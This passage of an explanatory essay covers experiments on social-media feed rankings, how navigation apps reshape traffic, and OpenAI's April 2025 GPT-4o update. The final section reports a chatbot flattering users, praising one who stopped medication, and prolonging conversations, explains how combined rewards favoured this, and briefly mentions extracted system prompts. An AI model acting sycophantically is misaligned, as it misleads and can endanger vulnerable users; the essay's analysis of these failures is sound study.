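Researchers have to assign feeds at random to find out whether ranked feeds change people. In the largest attempt, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They moved a randomly chosen part of each sample to a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the ranked one. The chronological feeds showed noticeably different political content, and the people who got them used the platforms less. The researchers detected no effect on affective polarization (the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one) or on the other political attitudes they measured. Related experiments that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

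For several years, these results were the best evidence that feed rankings have little political effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that the results come from switching a ranking off, and that switching one on might not have the opposite effect. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so those among them assigned to the ranked feed had a ranking switched on.

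Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people moved to the ranked feed treated the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable in 25.2% of their responses, compared with 19.6% for people who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on opinions, and neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

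The direction of the change fits what the feed contained. The ranking made conservative posts 19.9% more likely to appear, liberal posts 3.1% more likely, and posts from news organizations 58.1% less likely. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. People newly exposed to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative political activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same voices.

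This mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for the asymmetry has a weakness: the switching-on result is based on roughly 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They may have reacted differently from how other participants would have, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see. Reweighting the sample to match the other participants' age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits.

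### Changing the posts instead of the whole ranking

Replacing a feed's ranking changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. Other experiments change one feature of the feed at a time, which makes the cause of any effect clearer.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos. They altered the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which keep showing one political side, and "rabbit holes", which lead to more extreme material. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the altered recommendations had limited effects on opinions and caused no detectable polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The result is strong evidence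 against the idea that an evening of slanted videos converts people, but the exposure was too short to show much about the effects of watching them every evening for years.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did find a change within days on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that combined at least four hostile or antidemocratic features, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. The 1,256 participants spent three days on their normal feeds and seven on the altered ones, and most reported noticing no difference.

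On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees, but it is reassuring that opposite treatments had opposite effects of similar size. Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but these effects had faded by the survey after the experiment.

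The flagged posts made up about a tenth of the normal feed, so removing most of them changed only a small part of it. The earlier Meta experiments may have found no effect partly because a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 participants, except those in a control group. They tested five alternative feeds. The first promoted compassionate and reasoned posts, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third showed posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, the fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both sides, and the fifth inserted reliable news.

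On average, the five alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is a small change for one person, but Stray and colleagues note that the average gap among Americans has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes.

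The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the full effect of changing these feeds could be larger.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users of the engagement feed in the Bluesky experiment came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly over the eight weeks. A third feed, which made extreme and very frequent posters less prominent, exposed people to less toxic content. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

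### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they measure different outcomes. Party loyalty is among the most stable attitudes people have, and seven weeks of a different feed on X did not change it. Views on a current war or criminal case are easier to change, and following a new account takes one tap. An experiment that measures only party loyalty can therefore miss changes in which accounts people follow, which continue to affect what they see. This may explain why people became less polarized when they stopped using Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment, since deactivating removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking.

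The effects of changing a feed may level off rather than build up week after week. The seven-day experiment moved feelings by two degrees, and Stray and colleagues found a change of about 1.5 degrees over six months. This comparison is loose because the six-month study tested different, mostly milder treatments. Neither study would detect a change that takes a decade, or one that happens to people at fifteen and not at forty.

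The largest gap in the evidence is how ranking affects what gets posted across a whole platform. An experiment changes what a few thousand people see, while the platform's other users and publishers behave as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people gradually learn from ranking what to post, which changes the material available to everybody, including people who use a chronological feed.

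Suppose 10% of posts on a network are hostile, and engagement ranking raises the share that users see to 13%. Writers notice that hostile posts spread and write more of them, so after two years 20% of posts are hostile. Ranking still raises the share by the same proportion, so ranked feeds are now 26% hostile. An experiment comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones would then find an effect of 6 percentage points. But ranking has added 16 points since the start, and 10 of those also appear in the control group's chronological feeds.

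Nobody has measured those numbers for a real platform. The Polish party's estimate suggests that publishers can adapt a lot, while the finding that Bluesky users didn't change how they posted suggests that ordinary users may adapt little. Both could be true, because a small number of accounts write most of the hostile posts. Adaptation could also be beneficial. If a platform promoted constructive posts for everyone, professional writers would have a reason to write more of them. A browser extension used by a few thousand people can't create that incentive.

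### How much of this is evidence of steering

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that recommendations change people, which is the first premise of Russell's claim, although the effects are mostly small and sometimes absent. As on the toy news site, these changes can be a side effect of showing people what they react to.

The new follows on X are the best candidate for a change in users that increases engagement. A person who follows more accounts they find gripping has more reason to come back, and the effect appears within weeks, soon enough to influence the result of an A/B test. But the ranked feed is also more engaging from the first day. To isolate the gain from changed users, researchers would have to return both groups to the same feed and check whether the group previously given the ranked feed used the shared feed more. Gauthier and colleagues measured what those people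 would then see, but not whether they would stay longer.

Polarization looks only weakly linked to engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and in their preprint they reported no significant loss of activity when the extension demoted them. The published version did find a slight fall in time spent and likes, according to The Decoder. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the alternatives that reduced polarization cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. These results don't separate the effect of changes in people from the effect of changes in their feeds. Still, if making people more hostile reliably increased use, reversing it should have reduced use more consistently than it did.

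Evidence on selection has to come from inside the companies, because outsiders don't see the versions the companies rejected. The Facebook documents come closest to providing it. They indicate that publishers had changed in response to the metric, that staff knew this, and that the company would make wider repairs only if the metric didn't fall much. They don't establish that the angrier posts kept the metric up, which steering through publishers would require. Giving comments more weight would have raised the number of comments even if every party had kept posting exactly as before.

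The increase in time spent on X is also some evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts, and their rankings held people's attention on desktop slightly longer than X's own. X may be optimizing for replies, advertising revenue or its owner's preferences more than for time. But if its optimization missed a gain available from reordering posts, it has probably found few of the slower, harder-to-detect gains that come from changing readers.

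## Navigation apps and the traffic they predict

A navigation app can change the traffic it predicts within minutes, while a feed may need weeks or years to change its readers. The app can do this without changing drivers' goal of arriving soon, because it changes which road they take, and every extra car on a busy road slows the others.

### A thousand drivers and two roads

Suppose a thousand drivers make the same trip every morning. The highway takes 10 + x/50 minutes with x cars on it, so it takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everybody uses it. The side road always takes 25 minutes.

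If every driver knows the times and picks the faster road, cars move to the highway until it also takes 25 minutes, which happens at 750 cars. Nobody can then save time by switching, a state traffic researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium. It is also a stable point in the sense of performative prediction, because a forecast of 25 minutes for both roads comes true.

The equilibrium is wasteful because the highway no longer saves anyone time. The last driver to join it gains nothing and adds a fiftieth of a minute to each of about 750 other trips, or 15 minutes in total. The average trip is shortest when a highway driver's own time plus the total delay they cause to others equals 25 minutes. That happens at 375 cars, where each highway driver spends 17.5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 7.5 minutes.

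| Cars on the highway | Highway trip (minutes) | Side-road trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 17.5 | 25 | 22.2 |
| 500 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 25 (unused) | 30 |

The best split won't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the side road could save about 7.5 minutes by switching.

An app that reports accurate times can make the average trip longer than it is at equilibrium. Suppose the app shows all thousand drivers the previous morning's times, and they all take the route that was faster. If the highway was empty that morning, they all take it and spend 30 minutes. The next day they all take the side road and spend 25, which leaves the highway empty again. Trips alternate between 30 and 25 minutes and average 27.5, even though the times shown were always correct for the morning before.

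The swings shrink if fewer people respond at once. If a random tenth of the drivers check the app each morning and the rest repeat yesterday's route, the highway eventually carries between about 675 and 775 cars, and a trip on it takes between 23.5 and 25.5 minutes.

Traffic can also settle into a stable pattern and still be slow. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled two routes shared by app users, who respond smoothly to live travel times, and drivers with fixed habits. They proved that traffic in this model converges to a single equilibrium. But if many drivers use the app and follow it closely, average trips can get longer, and some cars may have to queue at the entrance even though the two routes have room for everyone. Storch, Schröder and Timme (2021), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced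 digital route choice support*, modelled app users who pool their travel times and other commuters who learn only from their own trips. In their model, the two groups can separate onto different routes, which wastes street capacity and can add to congestion.

Real people seem less likely to act in unison than the thousand drivers above. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game with two identical roads, each taking 60 minutes when traffic is evenly split and almost 100 when nearly everyone picks the same one. The researchers first had 50 AI agents play, all running on the same GPT model. When the agents knew only their own past trips, nearly all of them changed roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the emptier road cut the average to 64. The researchers then added a sentence warning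 that many drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, averaging 95 minutes, though any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching to the other road.

Twelve groups of human players stayed close to an even split, including those who got the tip and the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people took the road the agents avoided. Differences between people help spread them across the roads, and software that gives everyone the same answer removes some of those differences.

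### Learning routes from drivers who were already being guided

The two-road example assumes that drivers care only about time. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) found that people worldwide drove exactly the route with the shortest predicted time on only 38.9% of trips. Drivers also care about hills, scenery, road surfaces and safety, among other things, and few could say how many minutes each is worth.

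Inverse reinforcement learning estimates those trade-offs by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Google's system, every road segment has a reward of zero or less, which works like a penalty, and a route's reward is the sum of its segments' rewards. One standard version assumes that the probability of a driver taking a route is proportional to e raised to the power of the route's reward. A route with a reward of −10 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of −11.

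Training begins with a guess at each segment's reward. The algorithm calculates how often drivers would use each segment if the guesses were right, then compares this with how often they actually did. It raises the reward for segments that drivers used more than predicted and lowers it for those they used less. It repeats this over millions of trips. The finished rewards go into a database, and an ordinary search algorithm can then find the best-scoring route when someone asks for directions.

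The difficulty is scale, because the road network in the study has about 200 million segments. Barnes and colleagues developed a method that weighs many possible continuations for the next few segments and then assumes the driver takes the best-scoring route for the rest of the trip. Looking ten segments ahead gave the best routes in their tests. The largest model has 360 million parameters, including one for every segment in the network.

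They trained it on 110 million routes, tested it on 10 million more, and compared it with a baseline that used predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Accuracy, meaning an exact match with the whole route driven, rose in relative terms by 15.9% for driving (from 42.8% to 49.6%) and by 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The driving result is worldwide, while the two-wheeler result covers nine metropolitan areas.

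All of these trips came from active navigation mode, in which the app is already giving directions. A driver who turns left may prefer that road or may be following the app's suggestion. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, but they don't describe any step that separates preference from compliance. They acknowledge that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

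Suppose drivers would split evenly between two routes if left alone, and the app always suggests the first one. If 60% take the suggested route and the other 40% follow their own preferences, 80% of the logged trips use the first route. Under the formula above, that four-to-one ratio implies a reward gap of about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4), but the true gap is zero. The test won't reveal the mistake because the test trips also come from guided drivers. Chaney and colleagues described the same algorithmic confounding in recommender systems.

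The log also includes trips on which drivers didn't follow the app's directions. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the baseline favoured a long, narrow detour. The model learned from the logged trips to give the gated road a large bonus, presumably because enough drivers had gone through the gate despite the app's directions. The baseline's routes also exactly matched well under 100% of logged trips. This is weaker evidence of independent choice, because the baseline used historical travel times and may have differed from what the app showed on the day.

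Google could separate the two explanations better by recording the suggested route alongside the driven one and looking closely at trips where they differ. It could also randomly vary which of two nearly equal routes it suggests and measure how many drivers follow the suggestion. Without a step like these, retraining may make the app drift towards the routes it already recommends.

### Simulating Florence, Milan and Rome

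If many drivers request the same trip and get the same route, traffic concentrates on the same roads. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by simulating morning peak traffic in three Italian cities. They used GPS records of private cars to estimate where people travel, and got routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of simulated drivers following a service from 0% to 100%, ten points at a time. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

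Route diversity is the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses. It rose by about 1% at most at low adoption and began to fall somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption. The table shows the results in heavy traffic, relative to when nobody uses a service.

| City | Route diversity at full adoption | Carbon dioxide emissions | Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full |
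|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption | 17.6% to 36.3% |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | Google and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption. Mapbox and Bing: about 12% lower at best, at 60–70% adoption | 9.9% to 26.4% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service. Four of six services eventually raised emissions, by 0.5–9.1% | 26.0% to 33.7% |

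In most of these simulations, navigation services therefore reduce emissions until a large share of drivers use them. That share depends on how much spare capacity the recommended roads have. In Florence, the services send cars to a main road that would otherwise be only moderately busy, while in Rome they send cars to roads that are already full. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one driver may not save it when thousands take it.

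Lower route diversity isn't harmful in itself. Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the test on an artificial street grid. When all the cars made the same trip, route diversity and emissions both fell as adoption rose. Emissions stopped falling only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first and the best routes met at the centre.

The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the routes reflect typical traffic instead of live conditions and don't account for the jams that the simulated drivers caused. Live data could make traffic less concentrated or more so. An app could divert some drivers once a road filled up or, as with the two roads, send them all to the next road together. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that a real feedback loop between drivers and services would make the concentration worse. The figures for 100% adoption also assume that every driver follows one app,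 which doesn't happen in any real city.

### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google's own researchers reached a more favourable result in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021). They reconstructed a December day in Salt Lake City from location data and roadside sensors, then gave some of the cars the fastest route based on simulated live traffic. They chose the number of cars to match real use of Google Maps. These cars saved an average of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%.

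The averages cover only the cars that got directions. The others kept their original routes, and the paper doesn't report whether their trips became faster or slower, so the averages can hide a net increase in travel time. Suppose 500 cars are on the highway in the two-road example, so it takes 20 minutes, and an app moves 100 drivers there from the side road. The highway now takes 22 minutes. The 100 drivers save three minutes each, or 12% of their trip, for a total of 300 minutes. But the 500 drivers already on the highway lose two minutes each, a total of 1,000. An evaluation of only the app's users would show the 12% saving, even though the town's total travel time rose by 700 minutes, more than eleven hours.

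Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened in Salt Lake City. The day fell during the pandemic, when traffic was lighter than usual, and extra cars on an uncrowded road barely slow other drivers. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings when congestion returns. The Italian simulations suggest that those savings depend on how many drivers follow the advice and whether the recommended roads have spare capacity.

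The two studies mostly don't contradict each other. Both find benefits when some drivers get directions and traffic is light. They differ in whose trips they count, and the Salt Lake City study tests only one level of adoption.

### The streets of Leonia

Neither study covers the effects on people who live beside the road. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, an earlier version of the Italian paper by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, describes how navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, in 2017. Residents couldn't get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers in an Italian mountain area followed Google Maps around a highway queue and got stuck in traffic jams that ran through the villages.

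The suggestion may have been good for each driver when it appeared, and may even have stayed good if the highway was worse. But a driver's travel time doesn't include the delay to someone backing out of a driveway, so routing based on travel time doesn't account for it. Better forecasts wouldn't fix this, since an app that correctly predicted a two-minute saving through Leonia would still send the driver there.

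The Italian simulations, in which apps moved traffic onto highways and main roads, probably differ from Leonia because of traffic conditions. On a typical day the main roads are fastest, so drivers who follow an app use them more than drivers who rely on their own knowledge. When a highway is jammed, the fastest route may lead through a village. The simulations used typical traffic, so they left out most of the situations that cause trouble in places like Leonia. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) concludes that live information spread congestion through the road network. Theoretical work reviewed by Toso and colleagues likewise finds a trade-off in which more app users can relieve the main roads while adding traffic to the secondary ones.

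Towns have had some success in getting navigation apps to account for road restrictions, though not through road signs alone. Fremont, California, restricted a commuter route, but according to KALW (2017), a local radio station, Google Maps continued to direct people to it, and some drivers ignored the restriction when no police were there. Fremont then joined a data exchange with Waze, another navigation app. Cities report closed roads and new signs, and Waze gives them anonymous traffic data in return. More than a hundred public agencies had joined by then.

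Such an exchange helps if the app doesn't know a rule. It doesn't settle how much traffic a street should carry when driving there is legal, and the companies have not always accepted responsibility for sending drivers where driving is illegal. AlgorithmWatch's *Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law* reports that a Google representative, asked about directions that lead cars onto Berlin's cycle streets, answered that users were responsible for their own conduct.

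### Ten cities on alternate days

An app that guides enough drivers could aim for the best split of traffic instead of the equilibrium. Google has tried a modest version of this on roads in ten major US cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which Google's researchers published in *Nature Cities*.

In each city, the team picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and penalized them in the routing algorithm, so that it preferred any alternative with a similar travel time and similar types of road. For six months, whole cities alternated daily between the changed and the normal algorithm, a switchback design. The change altered the recommendation for under 2% of observed trips.

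Speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected segments, including the ones that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. An individual gains very little, since a 2% increase in speed saves about six seconds on a five-minute drive along targeted segments. Google nevertheless estimates that the combined effect could cut greenhouse gas emissions by thousands of tons per city per year.

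In the two-road example, a few diversions can matter because drivers who switch roads at equilibrium lose almost nothing, while everyone still on the highway saves time. At equilibrium, 750 cars take the highway. If 20 of them, or 2% of all drivers, switch to the other road, the highway trip falls from 25 minutes to 24.6. The 20 diverted drivers still take 25 minutes, and the remaining 730 save 0.4 minutes each, for a total of 292 minutes.

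The gain might shrink if Google made the change permanent. A highway that takes 24.6 minutes attracts drivers from a side road that takes 25, and if 20 of them switch, the highway is as slow as before. The experiment alternated the algorithm from day to day, so drivers who don't use the app had little chance to notice and respond. It is good evidence that changing a few routes speeds up traffic on the same day, but weaker evidence about the effect after a year.

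### Who agreed, and who gets the traffic

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool that has no reason to trick anyone. On the days when this experiment changed the routing criterion, some drivers saw a route that the algorithm had picked partly for its effect on other people. They could ignore the route, but they had no way of knowing that the criterion had changed unless someone told them.

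Google disclosed the experiment by publishing it. Its announcement doesn't mention notifying drivers or city governments beforehand. Smith (2026) objected on the conservative site RedState, in an article titled *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. "The long way" exaggerates, since the alternative routes had similar travel times. But the published speeds are averages over roads, so they don't show whether the diverted drivers arrived later. Cornacchia and colleagues, who had no stake in the experiment, write that large-scale tests on real roads would require explicit consent from drivers.

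A delay of a few seconds seems a minor harm, and drivers don't approve the normal algorithm either. It already chooses between nearly equal routes by criteria they never see, including rewards learned from other people's trips. These points are less convincing as a general defense of undisclosed delays, because people use a navigation app on the understanding that it is looking for the best route for them. A company that may add six seconds to a trip for cleaner air without telling the driver could use the same freedom to send the driver past an advertiser's shop.

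When the sacrifice is this small, the app could easily ask drivers to accept it. It could label a route as taking about the same time and easing congestion, and let the driver choose. Consent becomes harder to get as the gains grow. In the two-road example, the best split requires 625 drivers to accept a trip 7.5 minutes longer than the other road would take. If drivers instead gave the delay they cause to others half the weight of their own time, 500 would use the highway and the average trip would take 22.5 minutes. That would achieve 89% of the possible saving and reduce the sacrifice to five minutes. Çolak, Lima and González reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, using a model of centralized routing in which a moderate weight on the social good was enough to save significant time. An app could also rotate the slower route among its users, so that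 everyone saved time over a month.

None of this helps the people who live along the side road. Moving from the equilibrium to the best split raises its traffic from 250 cars to 625, and labelling the route in the app doesn't get the residents' consent. The Atlanta experiment moved cars from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mainly around the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh report that these peripheral roads maintained higher average speeds and lower overall emissions even with the additional cars. The rule about similar types of road should also have kept most diverted drivers off small residential streets. But speed doesn't measure noise or the danger to children crossing the road, and Google's announcement doesn't break the results down by neighbourhood.

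City governments are the obvious choice to represent residents, since they already decide where to put traffic lights, one-way streets and speed bumps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that officials could simulate a city with and without navigation services, find where the services add traffic near schools or hospitals, and ask the companies for specific changes. A company that can penalize 100 congested road segments when choosing routes could do the same for the streets around a school. Google's answer about Berlin, that drivers are responsible for their own conduct, is harder to defend now that the company has shown it can shift a city's traffic by changing a few numbers.

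### Large effects without new preferences

The ten-city experiment fits the definition of steering because the researchers raised their measure, road speed, by changing the traffic rather than by finding each diverted driver a better route. Google specified the change, so it wasn't drift, and it was probably good for most people. The routing algorithm, together with the team that set its costs, was also agent-like, because the team would have had no reason to raise those costs if diverting cars had no effect on congestion.

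The design could also matter for later tests. An ordinary A/B test would mostly miss an improvement in traffic, because both groups share the roads. Comparing whole cities on different days reveals the improvement, so a company can then select for it. The changes a company selects depend on what it measures. For example, an app scored on the accuracy of its arrival times could improve its score by sending more cars down the side road, which always takes exactly 25 minutes.

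The traffic jams in Leonia could have happened without such selection. An algorithm that finds the fastest route for one car at a time would give the same directions from the same traffic readings even if its directions had no effect on traffic. The jams occurred because many drivers received similar advice about a limited amount of road. A path-specific objective that protected drivers' preferences would have sent the same cars down the same streets, because changing what those drivers wanted would not have helped the app meet its objective.

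## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT's advice worse, but test users liked it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a reported case in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

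The April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published its main account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. When OpenAI updates ChatGPT, it often tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them into one model. Training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One of these changes added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

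Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes, in what it called an "early assessment", that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't publish the weight given to each signal, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that when a user asks about a poor business plan, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

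| Weight on user ratings | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two teams each propose a change that moves a quarter of the weight to user ratings, each change passes when tested alone because the candid answer still gets a higher reward. Together, the changes give the flattering answer a higher reward, so training makes it more common.

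OpenAI then ran its release checks on the finished model. The model generally did well on prepared test conversations, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, discourages it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

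Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what they informally called a "vibe check". Some reported that it felt "slightly off", though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. But the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

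The software developer Simon Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the episode, and the way the update was trained and approved supports his view. User approval served as a training reward, counted again in the A/B test, and influenced the launch decision because managers relied on that test. The test could easily miss excessive flattery, since people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model in a test. The testers were the only ones who noticed something wrong and whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval.

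In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when it arrives. Someone who quits a job with ChatGPT's encouragement may need months to find out whether the advice was good, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating.

The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

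The system prompt may have been part of the cause as well as part of the fix. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid flattery. If the texts are genuine, some of the sycophancy may have come from a sentence an employee wrote rather than from user ratings. OpenAI's account doesn't list the prompt among the causes.

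### The candidate called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH won the A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, found that HH's responses did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise.

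OpenAI's published account doesn't mention HH, the number of candidates or a higher return rate, but it confirms that the A/B tests cover usage patterns as well as ratings. A spokeswoman told the reporters that OpenAI watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in 2023. So OpenAI has acknowledged that return visits matter to it, but the claim that users returned more often with HH comes from unnamed employees.

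The two accounts also emphasize different things that the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific warning about sycophancy, not just a vague unease.

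The reported procedure resembles the earlier example of a team that picks whichever of ten wordings brings the most return visits, so it could have favoured flattery even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

Some evidence suggests that this began before April. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They say OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2024, OpenAI had announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the answers differed, so they could have drifted in ways it hadn't identified.

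Return visits are an ambiguous measure of good advice. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but a rise in daily use could still include people who are doing badly.

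The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to doubt that the rollback ended the problem. But we can't learn much from them about HH, which was the default for only a few days, and we can't use them to work out how often ChatGPT contributed to a crisis.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

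OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

The evidence is best for the sycophancy tests. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on prepared conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, so HH's more blatant flattery didn't inflate the improvement.

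OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance that the company introduced in October. The company was still testing for it in September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included it among six categories of tests for users under 18. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

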